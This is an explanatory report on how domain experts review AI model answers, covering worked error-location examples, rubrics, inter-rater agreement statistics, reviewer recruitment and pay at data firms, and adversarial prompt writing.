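# Expert review of AI model answers: how professionals find, locate and correct errors

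## What expert review of model answers involves

In expert review of AI model answers, people with professional training or experience in a field, known as domain experts, judge what an AI model has written about it. For example, a physician might review a model's advice on chest pain, or a physicist might check its derivation. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text in reply to a written request, or prompt. The reviewer decides whether an answer is right, how good it is or where it first goes wrong, and often writes a correction. Developers use the results to measure their models and train new ones.

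Many people now do this work. Mercor, a San Francisco startup that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

### Why some answers need an expert

Plenty of model output can be checked without an expert. In an example from Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, a model writes a function to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and a test program checks whether it returns 5 for 15 and 20. Problems from mathematics competitions have a single correct answer that a computer can compare with the model's. But *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) points out that the supply of such tasks is limited. Its 80 professional tasks include a request for an investment memo on a body that raises money for vaccination on the capital markets. The memo has to explain how the financing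 works, assess its risks and determine whether other causes could copy it.

Nobody can write an answer key for a memo, because good memos can differ in almost every sentence. Huyen points out that an open-ended request has too many correct responses to list. Without a key, a reviewer has to check the answer against the material it should be based on. Reviewers do the same with much shorter answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), one expert judging answers about a scientific paper returned to the paper to see whether the system had cited the right sections and whether its information came from the main text or the figures.

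Sometimes an answer key exists but covers only the final result. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three models had written to 79 very hard physics questions. Of these, 154 reached the correct answer, but 24 of the 154 contained a false step. Such a step is called a process error, whether or not the final result is right. A reviewer using only the key would have passed all 24. The count depends partly on one person's decisions. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled the disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label. The lead author decided the label in 16 of the 24 cases.

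The reference answer, which the question's publishers accept as correct, may also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were false or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer was based on ten million, but one million is just as standard. A reviewer has to know the field to see that a solver who chose one million had made no mistake.

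Some mistakes are invisible to a layperson. Huyen observes that most people can tell when a first-grader's sum is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral mathematics. Medical advice is harder to place on that scale because it comes in ordinary language and seems easy to follow. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 members of the public 15 chatbot replies about common health problems, five of them inaccurate. Between 11% and 36% of participants judged each inaccurate reply to be accurate. Only 42% rejected the inaccurate advice on chest pain; the rest accepted it or took no position. Participants who felt more confident about understanding health information were not significantly less trusting. However, the two researchers classified the replies as accurate or inaccurate themselves, and no clinician checked their classifications, so the reliability of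 the percentages depends on the researchers' medical knowledge.

### One review from start to finish

An accounting problem shows what a reviewer does. A company buys equipment for $120,000 and expects to sell it for $20,000, its salvage value, at the end of its life. The model has to calculate how much tax the depreciation saves over three years. Under the prompt's instructions, it must assume a 25% tax rate and use straight-line depreciation over five years, which charges the same share of the cost against profit each year.

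| Step | Correct working | The model's working |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Depreciation per year | ($120,000 − $20,000) ÷ 5 = $20,000 | $120,000 ÷ 5 = $24,000 |
| 2. Tax saving per year | 25% of $20,000 = $5,000 | 25% of $24,000 = $6,000 |
| 3. Saving over three years | 3 × $5,000 = $15,000 | 3 × $6,000 = $18,000 |

The reviewer works the problem independently, gets $15,000, and then reads the model's answer from the beginning. Step 1 leaves out the salvage value, so it gives $24,000 instead of $20,000. Steps 2 and 3 add no new mistake, since a quarter of $24,000 is $6,000 and three times $6,000 is $18,000. All three figures are wrong, but the reviewer only has to correct step 1 and recalculate the other two. The first error is roughly the earliest step that is wrong when everything before it is right.

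*ProcessBench* (2024), a test of whether models can find errors in mathematical solutions, gives a reason for stopping at the first error. After a wrong value enters a calculation, the later steps may follow valid rules without leading to anything useful, so it becomes debatable whether to call them correct. Two careful reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether step 2 above is correct.

An American accountant reviewing this example might also see nothing odd in the model's $24,000. The straight-line method in the prompt matches the older US regulation, Tax Notes' *Sec. 1.167(b)-1 Straight line method*, under which a business deducts the cost less the salvage value in equal yearly amounts. Section 168 of the *Internal Revenue Code*, in govinfo's text, instead treats salvage value as zero. But it also normally treats equipment as entering service halfway through its first tax year.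 If the company elects the straight-line method for equipment with a five-year recovery period, it deducts $12,000 in the first year and $24,000 in each of the next two. The total is $60,000, a quarter of which is $15,000.

The statute and the prompt give the same total by different methods. If the answer key contained only the figure $15,000, a solution that ignored the salvage value given in the prompt would pass. The reviewer has to check that the answer uses the prompt's method, and a good reviewer would also note that current US tax law uses a different one.

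### Four ways to record the judgement

How much of this review is recorded depends on the form the reviewer fills in. The simplest form asks for a single rating on a scale. A reviewer who cares about the total might give the depreciation answer 2 out of 5, and one who gives credit for the sound arithmetic afterwards might give it 3, but a developer couldn't tell from either rating that the error was in the salvage value. *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of expert-level tasks, criticises coarse scales and generic criteria such as "helpfulness" and "coherence" for this reason. Yeadon and colleagues had a similar problem in a pilot where they asked annotators to judge the coherence of each solution as well as its correctness. 92% of the coherence judgements were the same, so they dropped the question.

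A rubric splits the judgement into criteria, often weighted, that the reviewer marks one at a time. *Xpertbench* uses 15 to 40 criteria per task. In *ProfBench* the experts wrote about 15 to 60, then marked each answer yes or no on every criterion and gave a brief justification. For the depreciation problem, a rubric might award four points for subtracting the salvage value and two each for dividing by five, applying the tax rate and adding up three years. The model's answer would earn six points out of ten. A different expert might have written the criteria as results ($20,000 a year, $5,000 a year, $15,000 in total), and the same answer would earn nothing. Both rubrics are careful, and the scores differ only because the criteria do. Writing a good rubric is slow, and *RubricRAG* (2026), which explores how models might draft them, notes that even a domain expert can find it tedious and mentally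 demanding.

In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer sees two answers and says which is better, or that they are equal. The model's answer loses to one that reaches $15,000, but it beats one that leaves out the salvage value and also the tax rate, and so reports a saving of $72,000. The record then shows a win for a wrong answer. Comparison suits work that has no natural score, and Huyen says it is usually easier than grading each answer when quality is subjective. She also warns against it for questions of fact, where a preference can send the wrong signal, and a tax calculation is a question of fact.

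The remaining form is the step label, which gives the position of the first error. *ProcessBench* numbers the steps from zero and uses −1 for a solution with no error, so the model's answer would get 0 and the correct working −1. Yeadon and colleagues recorded separately whether the final answer was correct, so they could identify the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step. A step label locates the first error precisely but doesn't record anything else, such as whether the explanation was clear or the error mattered much.

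### How far two reviewers agree

All four forms depend on a person's judgement, and another person may judge differently. Projects therefore often give the same answers to two or more reviewers. Suppose two experts each pass or fail the same 100 answers:

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Expert A fails | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

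They give the same verdict on 85 of the 100 answers, so their percent agreement is 85%, but chance alone would give about 78%. Expert A passes 88% of answers and expert B passes 87%. If each gave verdicts at those rates without looking at the answers, both would pass 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%, and both would fail 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6%.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this part. With *p* for the observed agreement and *pₑ* for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

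κ = (*p* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

which here gives (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.31 when one carries the unrounded figures through. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The experts have covered a little under a third of the distance between the two.

In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, the statistician Martin Bland shows why the correction matters by imagining an observer who gives the same verdict every time. If expert B did this and passed all 100 answers unread, agreement with expert A would rise to 88%, but kappa would fall to zero.

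Is 0.31 bad, then? On one scale that Bland reproduces it counts as "fair". McHugh, writing about laboratory and clinical research, is stricter and would put little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60. But kappa also depends on how many of the answers are bad in the first place. Bland gives a simple model in which every observer has the same probability *q* of being right, whatever the true verdict. If *s* is the share of answers that truly deserve a pass, then

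κ = *s*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1)² + *s*(1 − *s*)]

If two experts are each right 92% of the time and 95 of the 100 answers are good, the model predicts 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.31, almost exactly the values in the table above. If half the answers are bad instead, the same experts still agree on 85%, but kappa rises to 0.71 even though their accuracy hasn't changed. A low kappa on a batch with few failures may therefore reflect the batch as much as the experts.

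A hundred answers is also a small sample. With Bland's formula for the standard error, the 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about zero to 0.63, which covers everything from no real agreement to a good deal of it. McHugh advises calculating both percent agreement and kappa, which seems right, and it helps to add the share of answers that failed. The statistician Joseph Fleiss extended kappa to more than two reviewers. Wang and colleagues used his version when two further experts re-marked 1,127 of their yes-or-no verdicts, and obtained 0.912. That is very high, but the experts were applying narrow criteria that somebody had already written, so it does not show that three experts would have written the same criteria.

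### Measuring a model and training one

A developer can use a finished review to measure the model or to train it. In measurement, also called evaluation, the model stays the same and the judgement goes into a score, so the depreciation answer counts as one failure among all the answers the experts marked. In training, the judgement changes the model. The model can learn to imitate the corrected working. A comparison can push the model towards the kind of answer that reviewers prefer, and a rubric score can act as a reward, so that training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts.

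Reviewers may see the same form whether their judgments are used to evaluate a model or to train it. Huyen notes that developers use the same pairwise preferences to rank models and to train them, and Wang and colleagues present rubrics partly as a way to extend reward-based training to professional work. Automated graders, models that judge answers in place of a person, are also becoming more common. According to *RubricRAG*, they are now used for evaluation and, in many settings, for training.

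The two uses, evaluation and training, can conflict. Once a model has trained on a question, its score on that question no longer measures how well it would handle a new one, so Wang and colleagues kept half of their tasks private. Reviewers' mistakes also have different consequences in each use. If an expert overlooks the missing salvage value and passes the $18,000 answer, the evaluation score will be slightly too high. In training, the same mistake rewards the model for leaving out salvage values.

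The same people often supply both kinds of judgement. Platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs to teach models and to grade them, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist and marketing writer, given the pseudonym Katya, through two Mercor projects. In the first, which ended within days, she wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then the ideal answers, then detailed criteria for what made them ideal. Her managers referred to the company that wanted the data only as "the client", and nobody told her what the data was for. In the second, she graded conversations between a chatbot and its users on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable.

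## Who the reviewers are, how they are chosen and what they are paid

Katya, the former journalist who graded conversations for Mercor, needed no licence because journalism doesn't have one. Her training was still relevant, because AI companies are in effect looking for editors who can judge whether a text is clear and accurate, according to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. Recruiters can check doctors' and lawyers' licences, but a licence doesn't prove that its holder can judge a particular answer.

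### What makes someone an expert

A recruiter can look for a credential, years of practice, a pass in a test or a record of accurate reviews. Candidates often have some of these but not others. In July 2026 Mercor was advertising for people to audit how a model builds an investment portfolio, assesses risk and plans withdrawals in retirement, according to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026). It wanted an experienced financial adviser, a wealth manager or someone with one of three qualifications, including certified public accountant. A certified public accountant who has only prepared tax returns could know less about portfolios than an adviser with no credential.

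A medical licence covers an even wider range of knowledge. The physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) could mark an answer right or wrong, and were told to decline only if they lacked the medical expertise to be sure. In one example from the instructions, the question is which vitamin matters for blood clotting, and the reference answer is vitamin K. "Phylloquinone", its chemical name, is therefore right, and "fat-soluble vitamins" is too general. Any doctor could judge those answers, but a dermatologist asked to check the dose of a heart drug for a newborn would hold the right licence and still need to decline. Being able to decline helps only if she notices that she lacks the knowledge, and a fluent answer may keep her from noticing.

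University projects often recruit students and match them to subjects. *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well search systems handle expert-level questions with images, gave each annotator about 50 questions in their own major. *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, used undergraduates with at least two years of coursework to check the subject matter. For judgements about risks to the learner, which seem to call for teaching experience, it used three doctoral students who each had at least two years of teaching or tutoring experience.

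For some tasks, no profession is relevant. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four annotators judge steps at which a model's reasoning might have failed on logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning problems. The researchers still call the annotators experts when they report the results. Even careful annotators needed help with one kind of failure, in which the model abandons an approach that could still have worked. They could rarely tell this from the text alone, so the researchers also showed them a record of how the model had reached that point.

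A record of accurate reviews would be the most direct evidence of a reviewer's skill, but it is hard to get. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI companies develop their models, quotes a 2022 paper whose authors recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They picked the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or label quality. The number of tasks a person has finished mostly shows stamina. Measuring accuracy requires correct verdicts to compare against, and companies often hire experts because no one has those verdicts yet. A project can partly measure accuracy by mixing in some answers that other experts have already judged and comparing each new reviewer's verdicts with theirs.

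### How Mercor chose the experts for its productivity index

*The AI Productivity Index* (Benchek, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes one process for selecting experts in enough detail to follow. The index (APEX) tests models on tasks from four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm and primary care physician. Experts in each job write the tasks and the rubrics.

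Mercor began with people on its own platform who had extensive professional experience, and gave priority to those who had labelled data before. Candidates had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. Those who showed excellent knowledge of their field, and who communicated and reasoned well, went on to a paid assessment of one to two hours, in which they had to write prompts and rubrics. Mercor gave contracts to those who passed, then kept in touch with them, gave them feedback and removed people who performed badly. The original index used 76 experts and the extended version 137, with an average of at least seven years in their industry.

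Candidates were chosen for interview based on their years of practice, given a contract based on the test and kept on based on their record. The test measures how well candidates put their standards into writing, which even an excellent physician may never have had to do. Because a mediocre physician may also write very clear criteria, it makes sense to examine knowledge in an interview as well. Neither stage, as Benchek and colleagues describe it, checks whether a candidate can find the mistake in a model's answer. APEX doesn't require this skill, because an automated grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks the answers against the expert's rubric. But for reviewers who have to locate errors themselves, the same process wouldn't test the main skill they need. Benchek and colleagues also don't say how many candidates failed at either stage, so it is hard to tell how demanding the process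 was.

After the experts were selected, reviewers also checked their work. They approved or rejected each prompt, then reviewed the rubric the expert had written for it. One published task, about a private equity firm considering buying a European wholesaler of heating and cooling supplies, shows why. The rubric requires an annual return to investors of 29.79% if the firm sells the business in the 2028 financial year, and accepts anything from 29.49% to 30.09%. If the expert made a mistake in the spreadsheet, every correct answer would fail, and only someone able to rebuild the calculation would notice.

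Mercor sells access to experts like these, which gives it an interest in the result. Fourteen of the paper's 17 authors work there, including the chief executive, Brendan Foody. The paper's main finding is that the leading models of November 2025 still had substantial limitations in professional work, and that the best of them met 67.0% of the criteria. This is also an argument for buying more expert data. The finding may well be true, and Mercor has published 100 example tasks with their rubrics, so outsiders can inspect some of the work. They can't inspect the 400 tasks behind the official scores, and the examples are an imperfect guide to those tasks, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.3% on the closed tasks and 45.4% on the open ones.

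### What the work pays

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of a Bloomberg article from late 2025, reports that Surge AI was offering startup chief executives and venture capital partners as much as $1,000 an hour. It also reports that Mercor, a competitor, listed rates from $20 to $185 for roles that included medical secretaries, film directors and private detectives. By February 2026 the $1,000 rate was in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

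*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, is a better guide to typical pay than headline rates. The job board reads the platforms' public listings every hour and calculates each platform's median hourly rate over the preceding four weeks. On 4 December 2026, it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate.

| Field | Platforms compared | Highest median per hour | Lowest median per hour |
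|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | 15 | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | 11 | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | 17 | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | 18 | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Median pay varies partly because platforms recruit for different jobs and in different countries. A platform that mostly recruits nurses will have a lower median than one that mostly recruits surgeons. Geography doesn't explain all of the variation, though. For roles open to US residents in the combined category of law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. A company that offers $37 an hour and one that offers $180 are unlikely to attract the same doctors, yet both can describe their reviewers as medical experts. Knowing what reviewers earned, as well as what degrees they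 held, can therefore help a reader judge how good they were.

University projects pay far less. *MRMR* paid $7 an hour, adjusted by about 10% for quality. An annotator who completed the usual 50 questions at ten minutes each would have earned about $58 before the adjustment. *SafeTutors* paid doctoral students $15 an hour and undergraduates $5. It also hired members of the public through Prolific, a British platform for online studies, and paid them $10 an hour, twice as much as the undergraduates who checked the physics. The undergraduates' rate was above the minimum wage wherever the project recruited them, and *MRMR* compares its rate to a teaching assistant's pay. In these projects, pay seems to have followed local wages more closely than expertise.

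### From the advertised rate to the money earned

Reviewers' income depends on how much work they get as well as on their hourly rate. The Star reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, or about $133 each. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* gives the company's average rate as $90 an hour, so $133 is the pay for about an hour and a half of work. The estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different dates and the same 30,000 people may not work every day, but it suggests that the average contractor earns far less than a full-time income at the advertised rate.

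The work is also irregular. In an essay that Longreads excerpted, a screenwriter named Fowler recalled that platforms had hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge and heard similar stories. At 6:30 on a Sunday evening, Mercor offered one of them, Katya, a job grading conversations, with the introductory call 45 minutes away. New tasks then arrived at short notice, and hundreds of people competed for them.

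Rates can also fall. On one large Mercor project, workers who tagged Instagram videos lost their contracts and were then offered nearly identical work for $5 an hour less. Mercor's head of communications called their claims inaccurate, and Foody said the company had described the original project as temporary, according to VnExpress. Tagging videos isn't expert review, but Dzieza found the same pattern in more skilled work. Katya's third project resembled her first, but she also had to find requests on which the model failed, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

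Reviewers do some of their work unpaid. A television writer told Dzieza that he switched off the company's time tracker while he read instructions, to seem faster, and worked unpaid whenever a task took longer than its target. Applying for projects also takes time. Katya applied for dozens and got three, and a company that uses an AI to interview candidates has little reason to interview fewer. In the six months before Dzieza's article, workers brought three class actions against Mercor, arguing that the company controls them too closely to treat them as independent contractors. A Mercor spokesperson told him that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job, and that project work can pause or end at any time.

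These conditions affect who does the reviewing. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who take a second one in the evening, and new holders of advanced degrees. Many of them may be excellent, but a surgeon with a full operating list can't start work on 45 minutes' notice, so answers about surgery may go to surgeons who are retired, still in training or no longer practicing. A worker who has to finish within a target time has a reason to stop checking once an answer looks plausible. She also depends on the person who approves her work for her next task, so when she is unsure, the safest verdict for her is the one that person expects.

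Confidentiality makes all this harder to examine. Under the contracts Dzieza describes, workers who discover which AI company they are working for must not tell even their colleagues, and they can describe the work only in broad terms. A reviewer therefore can't prove to her next employer how well she did. The platform keeps the record of her accuracy, and outsiders can't use it to judge the reviews.

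### Reviewers who use AI to do the reviewing

Data companies forbid their reviewers to use AI, but some do it anyway. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one admitted using it and showed him what appeared to be the termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit using AI and that it removes anyone it catches.

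The rule keeps the reviewer's judgement independent. If a reviewer asks a chatbot whether an answer is right and copies its reply, the record appears to show a human expert agreeing with a model when really two models have agreed, and they may well share a mistake.

The rule is hard to enforce. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, the supervisors who look for offenders are told not to use AI detectors, because these are unreliable. They also may not use AI in their own work, including translation tools and Grammarly. They look instead for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and suspiciously fast work. They may not tell suspects what gave them away, so a contractor who naturally writes like a chatbot could lose the job without learning why. Nobody has published how often the supervisors are wrong.

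Mercor supplies some AI assistance. Benchek and colleagues say that in-house tools built on language models gave the APEX experts immediate feedback on their prompts and rubrics, and that the experts remained responsible for what they submitted. The ban therefore applies to AI that reviewers bring to the task, but the company's own tools may still influence what they write.

Time pressure makes cheating more tempting. One retail specialist, whose job was to write requests that a model would fail, told Dzieza that the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to phrase a request that they couldn't answer, then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded artificial.

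Reviewers can also do damage without using AI. Another contractor told Cox they had chosen answers at random, or deliberately chosen the worst, to sabotage the training. One anonymous account isn't enough to tell how common this is, and the contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters. Supervisors looking for chatbot prose wouldn't catch it, because choosing an answer involves no writing, but they might catch it by giving the same answers to several reviewers.

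### Reviewers who work without a wage

Academic studies often use their own authors as expert reviewers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the lead author settled the disputes over physics solutions, and Denecke and Gabarron classified the health advice in their study themselves. Authors have good reason to take the time a difficult case needs, but they also know what the study is supposed to find, which could bias their judgement.

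*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) shows how much an author's verdicts can matter. Its author and two independent clinicians each judged whether the model had shown appropriate uncertainty in the same 50 answers, without knowing which model had written an answer or what the automated graders had decided. The author accepted 54% of the answers, one clinician 52% and the other 70%. The author and the stricter clinician agreed on 47 of the 50, with a kappa of 0.88, while the kappa between the two clinicians was 0.47.

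A majority vote among the author and the two clinicians would have given the author great influence. When the author and the stricter clinician agree, the other clinician's vote can't change the outcome, so the majority could differ from the author on at most three answers. The paper therefore treats the two clinicians as its main reference and the majority as secondary. The author's influence isn't evidence of bias, since an independent clinician reached almost the same verdicts. But reporting only the majority would have hidden a disagreement of 18 percentage points between two qualified people.

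Reviewers can be offered credit and prizes instead of wages. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions published in 2025, offered question writers co-authorship and a share of $500,000 in prizes. Co-authorship is more valuable to a postdoctoral researcher than to a practising lawyer, so it will tend to attract academics. Contributors who are rewarded only for questions the models get wrong also gain nothing by reporting that the models answered well.

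Some professionals check AI output because their own work depends on it. A mathematician who wants to build on one of the manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 has to know whether its proof holds, and she may spend weeks on a single step. She has no supervisor to please, but she may hope to see a rival method fail or her own conjecture confirmed. Because nobody assigns this kind of review, it can be very thorough on topics that interest specialists, while other work may go unchecked.

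### Experts and lay reviewers compared

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts and non-experts judge emotional support differently. For each of 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna write three replies, one as itself, one as a friend and one as a therapist. Clinically trained raters and members of the public then judged replies from this collection. One behaviour they looked for was endorsement, in which the reply agrees with the user's view of who is to blame or what caused the trouble, or intensifies the emotion.

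Where both clinically trained raters found endorsement, the majority of lay raters found it only 60% of the time. Their specificity, the share of cases without endorsement that they correctly left unmarked, was 86%. Lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have missed that the friend endorsed more than the default reply and the therapist less.

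The gap between lay and clinically trained raters may not come entirely from clinical experience. Two AI models with no such experience, given the same detailed definitions, also agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters. Lay reviewers might do better with more practice in applying the definitions, but *What Users Cannot See* doesn't settle this.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), lay crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. The paper suggests that the crowd workers gave speakers credit for good intentions, while the experts applied formal theories of empathic communication. Laypeople may know something about empathy that those theories leave out, since it arguably depends partly on how the recipient feels. This concern matters less in medicine, where a drug dose is safe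 or unsafe whatever the patient thinks of the wording.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated three models' answers to medical questions of the kind patients ask. The laypeople gave all three models similarly favourable ratings. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. Laypeople placed more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate. These correlations are only suggestive, because there were just 15 raters, most of the laypeople were young women in Europe, and most of the physicians were still in specialist training.

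All three comparisons treat the experts' view as the standard, so a lay reviewer can only match it or fall short. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) avoids this by measuring how well different groups agree, without assuming that anyone is right. Its human coders agreed less with each other on harder labelling tasks, and language models' agreement with the coders fell correspondingly. Crowd workers agreed less with the coders throughout. The task was labelling existing texts rather than judging AI answers, and the researchers gave the crowd only 20 texts, chosen from the easiest and hardest cases. The result still suggests that experts shouldn't be replaced with cheap crowd labour on the assumption that errors will average out.

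None of these studies compares paid with unpaid reviewers. Expert and lay groups often differ in pay as well as training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pay. The effects described above, on who signs up, how long they spend and whom they try to please, are therefore inferences from the incentives and from workers' accounts. To test them directly, researchers could recruit physicians in one specialty, randomly offer them either a wage or co-authorship, and give both groups the same answers, including some with errors that other specialists had already confirmed. They would need to count the physicians who declined each offer as well as the errors found by those who accepted.

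## How experts write prompts that expose errors

On her third Mercor project, Katya had to find requests on which the model failed. Data companies give this instruction because leading models answer most ordinary questions well, and a developer learns little by paying an expert to confirm it. The expert changes a request until the model gets it wrong. These failures help the developer identify the model's weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes.

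### From a first request to a recorded failure

Toloka's *Evaluating model reasoning with rubrics* describes how the company built a set of difficult questions for a developer, in fields including medicine and linguistics. An expert asks a question and checks the model's answer. If the answer is right, the expert makes the question more complex or asks for more detail, and continues until the model gives an inadequate answer.

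The depreciation problem illustrates how this might work. As before, the equipment costs $120,000, has a salvage value of $20,000 after five years and is depreciated by the straight-line method, and the tax rate is 25%. The equipment's book value is its cost minus the depreciation so far.

| Round | The expert's request | Correct answer | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much tax does a full year's depreciation save? | 25% of $20,000 = $5,000 | $5,000 |
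| 2 | The company sells the equipment for $76,000 after three years. How much tax does it owe on the gain? | Book value $60,000, gain $16,000, tax $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | The same, but the company bought the equipment on July 1, 2023 and sold it on December 31, 2025. | Book value $70,000, gain $6,000, tax $1,500 | $4,000 |

Round 2 adds a dependency, because the tax depends on the gain, which depends on the book value. Round 3 adds an exception. The company sells the equipment in the third calendar year, after owning it for only two and a half years, but the model deducts three years of depreciation. In a fourth round, the expert could remove the purchase date. No single figure would then be right, so a good answer would ask for the date or state an assumption.

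Once the model fails, the expert records the prompt, the wrong answer and a correct one. Toloka also collects several answers to the same prompt to make sure the model didn't fail by chance. Its experts then write yes-or-no criteria and a correct answer that meets all of them, and rate the prompt's difficulty from 1 to 5. Finally, they add irrelevant documents to distract the model. If the question is about one company's reports, for example, they might include reports from five others.

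Experts can make a prompt harder without making it more useful. *What it takes to catch AI when it's confidently wrong*, from Outlier, a platform that pays people to test models, gives the example of listing, in reverse alphabetical order, fifteen mammals that can't swim. Few people would ask for this. Outlier prefers realistic situations, such as a doctor choosing between two conflicting treatment protocols, and recommends looking for failures where two fields overlap or where recent news would change the answer.

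Toloka wants prompts that leave no room for ambiguous answers, while Outlier sometimes leaves prompts vague on purpose, to see what reader and level of detail the model assumes. Toloka's rule makes answers easier to mark, but real users are often vague, and a test without vague prompts would miss the mistakes that models make in guessing what those users want.

Changing a prompt can also make it invalid. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* automated the process with o3, an OpenAI model. It picked a criterion that a medical answer had met and rewrote the request once, for example by adding a distracting story, to see whether the new answer would fail that criterion. Two physicians checked 300 of the rewritten prompts, 100 for each of three techniques. They judged 92% of the "cognitive bait" prompts valid. A model that fails one of the other 8% may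 have done nothing wrong, so a second expert should check the final prompt as well as the answer.

Toloka sells this kind of data, and Outlier promotes a course in writing such prompts. Their accounts describe what experts do but don't show that the method works. Toloka says its approach is more effective than standard expert assessment but gives no figures. A fair test would have one group of experts revise prompts while trying them on a model and another group write difficult prompts unaided, then compare how many valid failures each group finds per hour.

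### Long prompts, dependent steps and conversations

A prompt can be long without containing dependent steps. An expert might ask for a patient leaflet of under 300 words that uses plain English, mentions no brand names and warns about alcohol. This tests whether the model keeps track of several constraints. A leaflet that names a brand can still meet the other constraints, and the reviewer can check each one separately.

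Round 3 of the tax problem is short, but its steps depend on each other, so one mistake about the length of ownership makes the book value, the gain and the tax wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions can still fail most multi-step tasks, but this is true only of long tasks. If each step has a 97% chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, the chance of a fully correct answer falls below half at the 23rd step.

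In a conversation, the expert reveals the facts over several turns. She could ask about yearly depreciation first, mention the sale in her second message and give the purchase date in her third. The model then has to revise a figure it has already given. Long conversations produce errors of their own, and they also make models harder to compare. If each model writes its own replies, the expert has to respond to each one differently, so the models soon face different tests.

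A test can give every model the same conversation by fixing the earlier turns and asking only for the next reply. HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test based on physicians' conversations, does this, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses it to compare medical models. However, this method can't show whether a model would recover from its own earlier mistake. Outlier recommends also checking for this recovery by asking the model to review its answer or giving it the fact it missed.

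### What selection does to a score

Keeping only those prompts on which some model has failed is called adversarial selection. Suppose that models A and B each fail 5% of prompts, and that their failures are independent, so that a prompt A fails is no more likely than any other to defeat B. On 10,000 prompts, the results would be:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
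| A fails | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

An expert works with model A and keeps the 500 prompts that A failed. A scores 0% on these prompts and model B scores 95%, although the two models are equally good. The scores would be reversed if the expert had worked with B.

Real models often share weaknesses. If B also failed half of the prompts that A failed, it would score 50% on the selected set. The comparison would still be unfair, but less so. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgements with people's in psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of visual tasks, found little overlap between the tasks that six models solved, but the best model solved only 9 of 85, so little overlap would be expected by chance.

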